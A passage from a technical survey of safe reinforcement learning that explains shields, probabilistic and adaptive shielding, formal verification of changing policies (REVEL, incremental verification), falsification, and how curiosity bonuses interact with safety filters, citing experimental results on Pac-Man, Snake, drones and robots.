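With δ = 0.5, the agent may take up to twice the risk of the safest action. The limit is 2 per cent if the safest action has a 1 per cent risk, but 80 per cent if the agent is already in danger and the safest action has a 40 per cent risk. If some action carries no risk, any δ above zero blocks every action that carries any risk. The rule always leaves at least one action available, but it sets no fixed limit on risk. Pranger and Könighofer use a fixed limit, such as 1 per cent, and fall back on the least risky action when no action meets it.

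Both rules can allow too much risk because they assume that the agent will behave as safely as possible after each action, which it may not. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a four-step task with an overall crash limit of 10 per cent. At each step, action A is harmless and action B crashes with probability 0.1. The shield allows B every time, because the agent could still stick to A from then on. An agent that takes B at all four steps crashes with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent. For one that picks A or B at random, the probability is about 19 per cent. A curious agent would choose B whenever B was the less familiar action, so it could well face a higher risk than a random explorer behind the same shield. A shield could keep track of the risk already taken, but such shields are hard to compute and tend to be overcautious.

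Jansen and colleagues tested their rule on the video game Pac-Man, with a simple learner that made random moves 5 per cent of the time. The shield looked ten steps ahead, using ghost behaviour they had observed in smaller mazes. Over 300 training games, it raised the share of wins from 4 to 84 per cent against one ghost, from 4 to 40 per cent against two, and from 1 to 7 per cent against three. Against four ghosts in a large maze, the learner never won with or without the shield, although its average score rose from −129 to 340. Several ghosts can surround Pac-Man, and looking ten steps ahead isn't enough to prevent this.

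Looking further ahead takes more computing time. The safety model of the largest maze had about 10¹² states even without the dots that Pac-Man eats, and computing the shield took about six hours. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) instead compute the shield during play in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, and only for the decisions the agent is about to face. In a two-player version of the game Snake, they could look 17 steps ahead in under a second.

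### Why blocked places can stay novel

None of these experiments used a novelty reward, so the following argument about how a shield affects a curious agent is an inference from the formulas.

The drone earns a counting bonus of 1/√(N + 1) for each action in each cell, where N is the number of times it has carried out that action there. A post-shield records each step under the executed action, as recommended. In 2A, the drone proposes east because it has never flown east from there, but the shield sends it north, and the count for north goes up by one. After 99 visits, the bonus for north has dropped to 0.1, while the bonus for east is still 1 because the shield always blocks that action. If nothing else separates the two actions, the drone will propose east on its hundredth visit and on every later one.

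Whether the drone would also make a special trip to 2A depends on how it uses the bonus in planning. Many curious agents receive the bonus only after a transition. A blocked transition never happens, so it earns no bonus and gives such an agent no direct reason to return. Other agents estimate the bonus in advance, for example from the disagreement between several prediction models. The blocked flight then makes 2A look valuable to them. An R-MAX agent, which assumes the largest possible reward wherever it lacks data, could keep returning to 2A forever because it would never get the data to correct that assumption.

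A pre-shield solves only part of this problem. It stops the drone from choosing east, but common algorithms set a cell's value to the value of its best action. If the algorithm includes blocked actions in that step, 2A still gets a high value and the drone still heads there.

A bonus that never fades can also bias the final policy. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns of this for noisy transitions, where the bonus persists even after the agent has gathered plenty of data. A transition blocked by a shield could have the same effect because the agent gathers no data on it.

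With a correct model and a worst-case shield, an agent that keeps returning to the boundary of the safe region wastes time but does not crash. With a probabilistic shield, the risk accumulates over repeated visits. If each visit ends in an action with a 1 per cent risk, the chance of at least one violation in a hundred visits is 63 per cent. A small error in the model is also most likely to matter at the boundary, since the nearest unsafe state may be only a step or two away.

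The Pac-Man shield could make this worse. When the learner stops making progress, Jansen and colleagues lower δ so that the shield allows more actions, and they restore δ once progress resumes. An agent that lingers at the boundary for its bonus makes no progress on the task, so the shield would loosen there.

### Penalties, masks and credit

The informed shield of Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues gives the learner a reward of −100 for each blocked action whenever the agent enters a state in which the shield blocks something. The agent doesn't have to take the action to receive the penalty, which avoids the main problem with penalties for the robot on the roof. A penalty of 100 would also far outweigh a bonus of 1.

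The researchers tested the idea on Snake with deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the value of each action. In one setting, the rewards encouraged the agent to cut off its opponent, which meant taking risks. They trained four versions for 270,000 steps and had each play 1,000 games with a strict shield and 1,000 without any.

| Training | Wins with shield | Wins without shield |
|---|---|---|
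| No shield | 913 | 870 |
| Shield, no penalty | 906 | 698 |
| Informed shield, blocking risks above 1% | 919 | 776 |
| Informed shield, blocking risks above 50% | 925 | 741 |

The second column measures how much the agents had learned about danger for themselves. The strict informed shield recovered 78 of the 172 wins that separate the ordinary shielded agent from the unshielded one, so the agent learned something from the penalties, but less than it would have from real collisions. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues suspect that the penalty comes too early, on an action that might lead to a collision only some steps later, which makes it hard for the network to learn the connection. This is a serious shortfall if the shield is removed after training. If a curious agent keeps its shield, the penalty only has to outweigh the bonus, which is easier, though these experiments did not include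 a bonus.

A gentler method is to mask the bonus. The designer sets the bonus of every blocked action to zero and leaves blocked actions out when the algorithm computes the value of a state. The drone then has no reason to propose east in 2A, but it doesn't learn that east is bad. This helps if the shield is wrong or later becomes more permissive, because a neural network trained on thousands of penalties may also avoid similar actions that are safe. Masking needs the full list of blocked actions, which a pre-shield already provides. A post-shield that only checks one proposal at a time would need extra work to produce that list.

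Recording each step under the executed action keeps the drone's estimates of the environment accurate, but on its own it leaves the count of the blocked action at zero, which is why the drone proposed flying east a hundred times. Recording the step under the proposed action would make the bonus fade, but the drone would also learn that flying east takes it north, which is true only while the shield is in place. A designer can avoid this tradeoff by keeping two records, one of executed actions for learning about the environment and one of proposed actions for the bonus.

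The designer can also reduce the bonus's weight over time. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* includes this option in its general formula. This eventually removes the agent's incentive to push against the shield's boundary, but also its curiosity about places it can reach.

### A discovery reward behind a safety filter

A robotics experiment comes closer to the combination. In *Platform-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safe Exploration of Cluttered Environments*, Calzolari, Sumathy and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot to map an area of 50 by 50 one-metre cells with 45 randomly placed round obstacles. The robot starts with an almost empty map and fills it in using a laser scanner with a five-metre range. At each step, it can move to one of the eight neighbouring cells or stay where it is.

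Their safety filter is a post-shield. If the proposed move would leave the area, hit an obstacle or cut a corner, the filter replaces it with the feasible move closest in direction. It checks only one step ahead, using the robot's own map. This is enough here because the obstacles don't move and the robot can always stop. A drone in a strong wind can't always stop, so a one-step check would let it fly into 3A.

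Calzolari and colleagues gave the robot a reward of 100 for mapping 98 per cent of the area and −1 whenever the filter replaced a move. They compared four rewards for all other steps.

| Reward for an ordinary step | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Below 60% of the map after 1,000 steps, with large differences between runs |
| 1 for each newly discovered cell | Much better coverage |
| The same, but −0.5 if the step discovers nothing | Better again |
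| 1 for each new cell, otherwise a term based on nearby unexplored regions | Over 99% after 1,000 steps |

The term in the last row depends on the *frontiers*, which are free cells next to unknown ones. Each frontier is scored by dividing the number of unknown cells around it by its distance from the robot, and the potential Φ is the highest score. When a step discovers nothing, the term equals Φ before the step minus Φ after it. As printed, this rewards the robot when Φ falls, which normally means moving away from a promising frontier, so the sign may be an error. With this reward, the robot mapped 95 per cent of the area in a median of about 605 steps across 100 test environments.

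They also trained each version without the −1 penalty, for a total of eight policies. The filter generally had to intervene more often for the policies trained without the penalty. This is the best evidence so far that an exploring agent relies less on its filter when it is penalized for interventions. The penalty also replaces the discovery reward, so an intervention can reduce the robot's reward by more than 1. If the replacement move uncovers 20 new cells, the robot gets −1 instead of 20. The rule therefore both adds a penalty and withholds the discovery reward, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

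Calzolari and colleagues' experiment does not test whether blocked places stay novel. The robot earns its reward by seeing cells, and it can see an obstacle from several metres away. Once the obstacle is on the map, the reward for seeing it fades, even though the robot never enters the cell. Moldovan and Abbeel's Mars rover could also see places without entering them. An agent that has to touch things to learn about them would be a harder test. Calzolari and colleagues report how often the filter intervened, but not whether the robot kept returning to the same obstacles.

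The best policy also worked on a real four-legged robot in small laboratory arenas. In ten arenas of 4 by 5 metres, it had typically mapped more than 95 per cent after 13 steps. In ten arenas of 6 by 5 metres, it needed 28 steps to reach 80 per cent.

### Safe but stuck

Keeping an agent safe does not guarantee that it will explore. One of the eight policies, trained with no discovery reward and no penalty, had mapped only 6.7 per cent of the area after 1,000 steps, although the filter blocked collisions throughout. The main cause was that the agent received no reward until the map was almost complete, but the filter could not detect or correct the failure.

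A shield can also make exploration worse. Könighofer and colleagues trained drones to fly past buildings in a light wind, with a limit on the probability of a crash within 20 steps. Drones with shields that allowed a risk of 3 or 5 per cent learned faster and collected more reward than a drone without a shield. A shield that allowed no risk forced the drone to fly all the way around the buildings, and its final reward was lower. By keeping an agent out of unsafe states, a shield can also deprive it of information that would help it understand its task.

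*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) describes another problem with post-shields that intervene only at the last moment. The agent reaches the edge of the safe region, the shield stops it, and the agent tries again, so it may oscillate there or get stuck permanently. The agents in the paper did this without any novelty reward, because the best route they had learned ran through an obstacle. A curious agent might keep trying for the same reason and also to earn its novelty reward.

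They respond by planning around the shield before the agent reaches the edge. At each step, the algorithm checks whether the agent's policy stays safe for the next N steps. If it does, the agent carries on. If it doesn't, the algorithm copies the agent's value estimates for all the states within N + 1 steps and updates the copy by simulating moves in a model of the environment. The shield is active in the simulation too, so it replaces each unsafe move with a safe one, and the agent receives the replacement's reward. The agent then picks its next action from the updated copy, and the shield checks that action again before the agent takes it.

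Jin and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid and then placed new obstacles across its best route. Without a shield, the agent crashed. With an ordinary shield that replaced unsafe moves with a stop, it stood still forever. With N = 0, it was still going round in a loop after 30 steps. With N = 1, it found a way round, and from several starting points its routes were on average only 6 per cent longer than the shortest possible. In a second grid, where a closed gate opened at the third step, the ordinary shield did best because waiting at the gate was the right move.

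The look-ahead makes each step slower. In the first grid, a step took 1.15 seconds with N = 1 and 1.76 seconds with N = 2, compared with 0.72 seconds for an agent retrained from scratch with the new obstacles. Moving obstacles are a bigger problem, because an obstacle that can move one cell at a time could be in any of up to 25 cells by the third predicted step. That is more than half of these grids, so a shield that avoided all those cells would leave the agent little room to move.

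The method could in principle also help a curious agent. A simulated attempt to fly east from 2A would end in 2B or 3B, and the algorithm would learn that flying east from 2A earns no bonus. But Jin and colleagues used their shield only after training with occasional random moves and no novelty reward. The simulation also needs a model that covers the relevant states. If the model has no entry for a move, the algorithm keeps its old estimate, and a curious agent heads for the places where entries are missing.

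## Keeping a policy verified while it keeps changing

A shield checks actions, so its guarantee does not depend on how the agent chooses them. If an engineer could prove the policy itself safe, the agent would not need a shield, which can block harmless actions if it is overcautious. But the proof would hold only for the exact policy the engineer checked, and a learning agent keeps changing its policy.

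### Why one update can undo a proof

Suppose a neural network flies the delivery drone. In cell 2A, it rates flying north at 0.51 and flying east at 0.50, so the drone flies north, and a verifier confirms that the wind cannot force a crash. The drone then spends a morning at the other end of town, and the network trains on the new data. Because the same weights produce the ratings for every cell, this also shifts the ratings in 2A. A shift of 0.02 is enough to send the drone east, where the wind can push it into the building. A novelty bonus shrinks with every visit, so it may keep changing the policy even after the drone has learned its task.

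The network can be verified again after every update, but each check takes a lot of computation. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. When each unit is fixed as either on (passing its input through) or off (outputting zero), the network is a linear function and easy to check. But 30 units can have over a billion on-off patterns, so verifiers use *branch and bound*. They compute a rough bound on the network's output over a whole region of inputs, and if that bound is inconclusive, they pick one unit and treat "on" and "off" as separate cases. This usually avoids checking most of the patterns, though not in the worst case.

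Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020) report in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* that the best tools of the time failed to verify a single network from their control tasks within half an hour. Even at half an hour per check, verifying a network after each of 1,000 updates would take about three weeks.

A verifier can save time by reusing earlier work. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) keep the tree of case distinctions from the old proof, remove the distinctions that helped little, and start the new proof from the remaining tree when the weights change. In their small worked example, the new proof needs three bound computations instead of nine. The average speedup was 2.4 times for image classifiers and 3.8 times for aircraft collision-avoidance networks. At 3.8 times, the three weeks would shrink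 to five and a half days. The method works best when the old and new networks behave alike, as when an engineer rounds the weights to save memory. Hundreds of learning updates may change a policy much more than rounding does. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reports speedups of up to 1.9 times, but for a series of related questions about one unchanged network.

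### REVEL proves a simpler policy instead

Anderson and colleagues' method, REVEL, avoids verifying the network by pairing it with a *symbolic policy*, a short list of linear rules that a verifier can handle. The designer supplies the first symbolic policy and a worst-case model of the environment, which gives all the states that might follow each action.

For example, suppose a car must not exceed 10 m/s. At each step, the symbolic policy g changes the speed by (8 − v)/2, where v is the current speed, and the road may add or subtract up to 0.5 m/s. Working forward from a standstill, the verifier finds that the speed stays between 0 and 9 m/s. This range is an *inductive invariant*, written φ. It contains the starting state and no unsafe states, and the car never leaves it while following g.

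REVEL then combines g with a neural network f into one policy:

h(s) = f(s) if every state that could follow f(s) lies in φ, and g(s) otherwise.

If the network outputs an increase of 0.4 when the car is moving at 8 m/s, the next speed would be between 7.9 and 8.9, so the car speeds up by that amount. If the network outputs an increase of 1, the next speed could reach 9.5, which is still legal but outside φ, so g holds the speed at 8 instead.

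Training repeats a cycle of three steps. The first, *lifting*, trains a network to imitate the current symbolic policy and uses it as f. The second, the *update*, changes the network through ordinary reinforcement learning. The proof covers g and φ and doesn't depend on f, so the combined policy stays safe whatever actions the network proposes.

The third step, *projection*, searches for a new, provably safe symbolic policy that behaves as much like the combined one as possible. The algorithm cuts a region of the state space in two and fits a linear rule to each half. While fitting a rule, it computes a box of nearby parameter values that are all provably safe, takes a learning step, and moves the result back into the box if the step went outside it. The verifier therefore only has to check rules close to those that learning passes through. In the car example, projection might produce the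 rule (9 − v)/2, which keeps the speed between 0 and 10. With this wider φ, the car may speed up by 1 at 8 m/s.

### REVEL's results and running times

Anderson and colleagues tested REVEL on ten simulated control tasks, including driving under a speed limit, steering around an obstacle and following another car. They compared it with DDPG, a standard learning algorithm to which they added a penalty for safety violations, and CPO, which is designed to keep expected violations under a limit. None of the three used a novelty reward. DDPG and CPO each broke the safety constraint in eight of the ten tasks. The table gives average violations per training run for six of the tasks, and the time REVEL spent on its network and on its symbolic policies.

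| Task | DDPG violations | CPO violations | REVEL, network (s) | REVEL, symbolic policy (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy road | 1,130.4 | 8,526.4 | 962 | 12,793 |
| Noisy road, two dimensions | 107.4 | 0 | 935 | 25,514 |
| Obstacle on the route | 96 | 118.6 | 4,365 | 21,661 |
| Pendulum | 92.4 | 9,906 | 1,292 | 113 |
| Following a car | 4 | 673 | 1,097 | 56 |
| Loop around an obstacle | 4,956.2 | 22.4 | 4,361 | 15,892 |

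REVEL's task performance was about as good as DDPG's, or better, in seven of the ten tasks. In four tasks, it also beat a version of itself that never updated the designer's initial symbolic policy, twice by a wide margin, so updating that policy has some benefit.

It also takes most of the time. Each run produced only five new symbolic policies. On the two-dimensional noisy road, each took about 85 minutes, while all the network training together took 16 minutes. On the pendulum and car-following tasks, which have simple safety conditions, each took less than half a minute.

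The guarantee holds only for a fixed number of steps, and it assumes that the worst-case model includes everything the environment can do. Anderson and colleagues built a model for each task by hand from the task's physics, and REVEL never revises it. A later method called VELM instead learns its model during training.

### What projection throws away

A few linear rules can't reproduce everything a neural network has learned. Since the next cycle begins with a network that imitates the new rules, whatever the projection missed has to be learned again. Anderson and colleagues bound the resulting loss. Over T cycles, the average cost of the symbolic policies exceeds that of the best possible symbolic policy by at most the order of

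σ√(1/T + ε) + β + Lζ

where ε is the projection error, σ measures the noise in the learning signal, β its bias, and L how sharply that signal can change between similar policies. The last symbol, ζ, is the probability that the symbolic policy has to take over. More training shrinks only 1/T. If ε is 0.01, the square root never falls below 0.1.

The ζ term matters most for a curious agent. When the symbolic policy takes over, the action no longer depends on the network, so the network learns nothing useful from that step. A novelty bonus that draws the agent to the edge of φ would raise ζ and loosen the bound. The bound also assumes a fixed cost function, and a fading bonus changes the cost from one cycle to the next. After REVEL spends 85 minutes imitating a curious policy, the places that attracted the policy may no longer be novel. The safety proof would still hold, but the bound gives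 little information about how well such an agent would learn.

### Running the shield only where the proof fails

Once training is over and the weights are fixed, an engineer has time for a slower check of the network itself. This check rarely proves the network safe for every input, but *Verification-guided shielding* uses proofs that cover only some inputs. The verifier divides the possible inputs into regions and tries to prove for each that the network never chooses a forbidden action there, such as turning right with an obstacle close on the right. The robot then runs its shield only in regions where the proof failed.

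The time saved depends on how often the robot is in proven regions. If each call to the shield takes 20 milliseconds and 90 per cent of the robot's steps fall in proven regions, the average shield time drops to 2 milliseconds per step, plus the time to look up the region. But if the unproven regions are doorways and the robot spends half its time in them, the average shield time is 10 milliseconds per step, even if doorways occupy only a small share of the input space.

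The proof covers every input in its region, including inputs that did not occur in training, but it applies only to the weights that the verifier checked. If the agent keeps learning, the map of proven regions is out of date after the first change to the weights, and the shield has to run everywhere until the verifier has produced a new map.

### Removing the shield after training

Designers may want to remove the shield because it is too cautious or because a network without one is simpler to analyse. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of removing it in six grid worlds where agents could not see the full state. The shield kept track of every state the agent might be in and allowed only actions that were safe in all of them. Like the drone's worst-case shield, it needed no transition probabilities.

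The agents trained for 5,000 episodes without a novelty reward, using REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that samples actions from learned probabilities. In two of the four settings, Carr and colleagues kept the shield fully active for the first 1,000 episodes, then either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability that fell gradually to zero. An episode can contain at most one violation, and the counts are averages over the six worlds.

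| Setting | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden switch-off | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual switch-off | 27 | 5 |

All 1,867 violations in the third row came after the shield was removed, so the agents broke the constraint in nearly half of the remaining 4,000 episodes. They had learned to reach their goals with the shield in place but had never experienced what it prevented. The gradual version lets a few unsafe actions through while the shield still blocks the rest, and the agent learns from the penalties. This works well, but the agent still has to violate the constraint to learn, and 27 violations are too many if each one destroys a robot.

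A curious agent would probably do worse if the designer suddenly switched off the shield, because its curiosity bonus may still be highest for the actions the shield had been blocking. The designer would first have to mask that bonus or let it fade.

### Using curiosity to look for failures

An engineer who cannot prove a policy safe can still search for a case where it fails, which is called *falsification*. In *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025) combine this search with a model checker, a program that exhaustively tests a finite model. They group the states in a log of past behaviour into a small graph, label a group unsafe if a learned estimate of its future safety costs is too high, and use the model checker to test whether the policy is likely enough to reach its goal without entering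 an unsafe group.

If the checker finds a problem, the policy fails. If it finds none, the algorithm searches for violations, because the log may not cover the dangerous part of the environment. It runs the policy from each of the logged states with the highest estimated risk. At every step, it measures how much five neural networks disagree about the current state and action, much as a disagreement bonus does. If they agree, the situation is familiar, and the algorithm alters the state to make it less so. It records a violation whenever the estimated risk passes a threshold.

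This is directed exploration, but curiosity guides the tester, and the policies under test were trained without a novelty reward. In two navigation tasks, the search found 94 and 86 violations, while the model checker found between 5 and 11 in each. The search needed one run to find its first violation in every task, whereas a search guided by disagreement alone needed up to six. In a simulated insulin-dosing task, a rival method guided by risk found more violations (100), but they were much closer to situations already in the log.

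After Le and colleagues added a safety component that switches to a cautious policy when the estimated risk is high, the model checker found no violations in either navigation task, but the search still found 63 in one and 57 in the other. The checker's clean result therefore did not show that the policy was safe. One reason is that the checker examines the graph rather than the policy. Even with their preferred way of grouping states, the graph preserved the policy's action in only 51 per cent of groups in one navigation task and 37 per cent in the dosing task.

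Le and colleagues also offer a theorem that the chance of missing every violation is at most δ. It assumes that every unsafe run either appears in the graph or starts in a group marked as risky. This is close to assuming the conclusion, and they warn that the graph may omit critical transitions. The theorem also has no term for the number of test runs (100 in the experiments). The violations they found are more convincing than the theorem, but these too depend on the learned risk estimate. The safety component uses the same estimate, so a danger that the estimate misses would escape both the tests and the safety component.

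### Measuring violations during training

A rough measurement can require little enough computation to repeat throughout training. In *Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues (2025) replace a verifier's yes-or-no answer with a *violation value*, the size of the part of the state space in which the current policy breaks a safety property. They subtract a penalty based on this value from the agent's reward.

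Computing the value exactly is too slow, so the method estimates it from samples. For the roof robot, a property might forbid driving forward within half a metre of the edge. The computer draws 1,000 positions from that strip and runs the network on each. If the network would drive forward in 30 of them, the estimate is 3 per cent. The robot doesn't have to visit any of these positions, so it can receive a penalty before it falls.

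Someone still has to supply the property, and *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (2023) relies on the designer's knowledge of the task for this. *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2023) instead generates properties from unsafe interactions during training. This spares the designer the work, but the robot has to act unsafely first. One fall could then produce a penalty for the whole strip.

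Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues report that their method visits unsafe states less often and performs better than existing methods, both on standard benchmarks and in real robot navigation. But it doesn't guarantee that the policy avoids unsafe states. If the network makes the forbidden choice in 0.1 per cent of the strip, 1,000 random samples have a 37 per cent chance of missing it. The penalty is also just one term in the reward, so a large enough novelty bonus can outweigh it.

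### What stays verified at each moment

| Scheme | While the policy is changing | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying the finished network | Nothing | That exact network |
| REVEL | Every combined policy, for a fixed number of steps | The final combined policy, for the same number of steps |
| Verification-guided shielding | Only what a shield running everywhere guarantees | The network in proven regions, the shield's actions elsewhere |
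| Shield kept on | Every executed action | Every executed action |
| Shield removed | Every executed action until removal begins | Nothing |
| Falsification | Nothing | Nothing, but the engineer has a list of failures |
| Violation penalty | Nothing, but the agent has an estimate of its violations | Nothing until someone verifies the final network |

Only REVEL and a permanent shield keep a guarantee through every update, because neither proof depends on the network. A novelty reward can therefore change the network any number of times without invalidating either proof. Both proofs still depend on the designer's model of the environment.

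## Learning the safety model while exploring

A designer with a map of the town can tell which cells the wind might push the delivery drone into, but may not know how often that happens. The worst-case shield works without this probability, but a shield that accepts small risks requires it. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, guarantees safety throughout learning but assumes the probabilities that matter for safety are known. If they aren't, the drone has to fly to collect the data for estimating them.

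### Intervals in place of probabilities

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) assume that the designer knows which states can follow each action, but not how likely each one is. While the agent learns its task, their program counts the outcomes of each action and turns the counts into an interval for each probability. The result is an *interval MDP*, a Markov decision process with intervals in place of exact probabilities.

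Suppose the drone's risk of hitting the building when it flies north from cell 4A, as estimated from the data, is between 10 and 30 per cent, and the designer accepts at most 20 per cent. A *robust* shield uses the highest value in the interval, 30 per cent, and blocks the flight. An *optimistic* shield uses the lowest, 10 per cent, and allows it. The gap between the two risk estimates grows as the shield checks more moves ahead. If the drone makes two such moves in a row, its total risk is between 1 − 0.9² = 19 per cent and 1 − 0.7² = 51 per cent. The optimistic shield still allows the trip because 19 per cent is under the limit.

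An action is safe enough if its whole interval lies below the limit, and too risky if its whole interval lies above. If the limit falls inside the interval, there isn't yet enough data to tell. A robust shield blocks these uncertain actions along with the risky ones. Brorholt and colleagues found that this can stop learning altogether, because a blocked action produces no data, so its interval stays wide and the shield keeps blocking it.

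### The price of permission

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple way to compute the intervals. After n trials, the true probability lies within

√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

of the observed frequency, except with probability at most δ. Suppose the limit is 10 per cent, the designer wants δ = 0.01, and 5 per cent of the drone's trial flights north from 4A have ended in the building. A robust shield will allow the flight once this half-width has shrunk to 5 percentage points, which takes ln(200) / (2 × 0.05²), or about 1,060 trials. If the true risk is 5 per cent, those trials bring about 53 crashes. All of them happen before the shield has enough evidence to allow the flight.

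The amount of data needed depends mostly on how far the true risk is from the limit. The following figures hold if the observed frequency equals the true risk.

| True risk | Limit | Trials needed | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 265 | 0 |
| 5% | 10% | 1,060 | 53 |
| 5% | 7.5% | 4,239 | 212 |
| 0.5% | 1% | 105,967 | 530 |

Trying a harmless action only takes time. But when the risk and the limit are both ten times smaller, the shield needs a hundred times as many trials, which produce ten times as many violations.

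Hoeffding's inequality requires more trials than necessary when events are rare. An exact binomial calculation gives the same confidence that the risk is below 10 per cent after 240 trials with 12 crashes, instead of 1,060 trials, but the drone still has to crash. Each action needs more trials when a whole model has to be right. To be 99 per cent sure of 1,000 probabilities at once, the usual method divides δ by 1,000, which raises the number of trials Hoeffding's inequality requires for each action like the flight from 4A from 1,060 to 2,442.

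An optimistic shield allows the flight from the start, even if the true risk is above the 10 per cent limit. If that risk is 30 per cent, the lower end of the interval rises above the limit only after about 67 flights, about 20 of which end in a crash.

The half-width shrinks as 1/√n, like the counting bonus. A curious agent's bonus is therefore highest for the actions that a robust shield is most likely to block for lack of data. If the designer let the agent try those actions, curiosity would speed up data collection. An agent that moves randomly on 5 per cent of its steps, with four actions to choose from, tries a given blocked action on 1.25 per cent of its visits to 4A, so it would need about 85,000 visits to make 1,060 trials. A curious agent could make them in little more than 1,060 visits, but the expected number of crashes is 53 either way.

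### A shield that learns alongside the agent

Brorholt and colleagues combine learning the task, estimating the model and building the shield in one loop. The agent learns by Q-learning, which keeps a table of how valuable each action is in each state. Every 1,000 episodes, the program recalculates the intervals from all the data so far, and the PRISM model checker uses them to compute a new shield.

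The shield allows an action if the agent, acting as safely as possible afterwards, would have at least a 95 per cent probability of staying safe for the next 100 steps. When no action meets this threshold, the shield allows every action whose probability is within one percentage point of the safest action's. A robust shield makes pessimistic estimates, so at the start, when it has no data, almost every action looks unsafe. If they all look equally unsafe, this fallback rule allows all of them.

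They compare three ways of estimating the probabilities. One uses Hoeffding's inequality, and they call its intervals PAC, for "probably approximately correct". The default method, *linearly updating intervals* (LUI), starts with a wide interval and treats it as if it came from a small number of earlier trials. Suppose the interval for a crash runs from practically 0 to 1 and counts as ten trials. After 180 flights with 9 crashes, its upper end is

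(10 × 1 + 9) / (10 + 180) = 0.10

so the shield can allow the flight after 180 trials instead of 1,060. If new data contradict the interval, the method gives the old interval half as much weight. The third method produces a single estimate without an interval. It starts by treating all possible outcomes as equally likely, so an untried action that could end in either a crash or a safe landing has an estimated risk of 50 per cent.

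Only the PAC intervals come with a statistical guarantee. In these experiments, there is a 90 per cent probability that all of them contain the true values, provided the designer's list of possible outcomes is complete. If the list omits a building, more counting will not correct the intervals to include it. LUI gives up the guarantee for speed, but its estimates converge to the true probabilities if the agent tries every action often enough.

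### Results in five environments

Brorholt and colleagues tested 21 configurations and repeated each run 100 times. In *aircraft*, a plane must keep its distance from another plane that changes altitude at random. In *antlion*, an ant must get past a predator and may slip towards it. In *sinkholes*, an agent can slip into holes on its way to several goals. In *crossroads*, the agent can take a safe road or a riskier but more rewarding one. In *gravity*, the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well that can drag it in. The table shows the final policy's reward and its probability of an unsafe episode with the default robust LUI shield.

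| Environment | States | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1,665 | 14.89 | 8.3% |
| Antlion | 400 | 5.27 | 4.5% |
| Sinkholes | 400 | 57.05 | 3.6% |
| Crossroads | 202 | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| Gravity | 2,000 | 8.27 | 3.9% |

In most environments, the learned shield allowed about as many violations during training as an "oracle" shield built from the true probabilities. Not having the true probabilities mainly reduced the reward. In the gravity environment, the oracle's agent earned 19.86 with 4.5 per cent unsafe episodes, more than twice the reward of the learned shield's agent at about the same risk. An agent without a shield earned 30.35 there, but 99.2 per cent of its episodes were unsafe, even though its rewards included a penalty for violations.

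The aircraft result exceeds the 5 per cent limit. The other plane moves at random, so its behaviour takes more data to learn than a fixed obstacle does, and the shield mostly relied on its fallback rule. The robust shield also kept the agent on an imperfect route, even though a safer one might have existed. The agent found this route early and flew it often, which narrowed the intervals along it and made its worst-case risk look lower than that of less explored routes. Pessimism about the unknown can therefore produce a less safe policy. Optimistic shields let the agent explore until it had evidence of danger.

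The effect of updating the shield more often varied by environment. When the program updated it every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000, the share of unsafe episodes in antlion rose from 4.0 to 9.7 per cent and the reward fell from 6.06 to −10.74. In gravity, the share of unsafe episodes fell from 8.2 per cent to zero, but the reward also fell, from 12.92 to −2.32. In sinkholes, the reward rose from 57.93 to 78.71. Each update changes which actions the agent can use, so rewards in three of the environments dropped after the first update and recovered as the agent adapted.

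### How far ahead the shield has to look

Accurate probabilities don't help if the danger lies beyond the shield's horizon. Brorholt and colleagues varied only the number of steps the shield looks ahead.

| Steps ahead | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
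| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

In crossroads, the agent chooses a road on its first move and then follows it for 100 steps. With a lookahead of up to 75 steps, the shield allowed the risky road, and 40.1 per cent of episodes were unsafe. At 100 steps, it blocked that road and the violations stopped. Brorholt and colleagues describe the risk as present at every step, but most of it must come late. If it were spread evenly, the chance of a violation within 25 steps would be about 12 per cent, and a shield with a 5 per cent limit would have blocked the road.

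In the gravity environment, risk and reward both fell gradually with each extension of the lookahead. Aircraft episodes end after 20 steps, so looking further ahead made no difference. A designer who doesn't know how long a danger can take to develop can't be sure of picking the right horizon, and the data may not reveal it until the agent has followed a risky course of action to its end.

### Random exploration outside the shield

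A robust shield can block the actions that would show it to be wrong, so Brorholt and colleagues let the agent ignore it on 5 per cent of steps. On those steps, the agent picks at random from all its actions, including the blocked ones.

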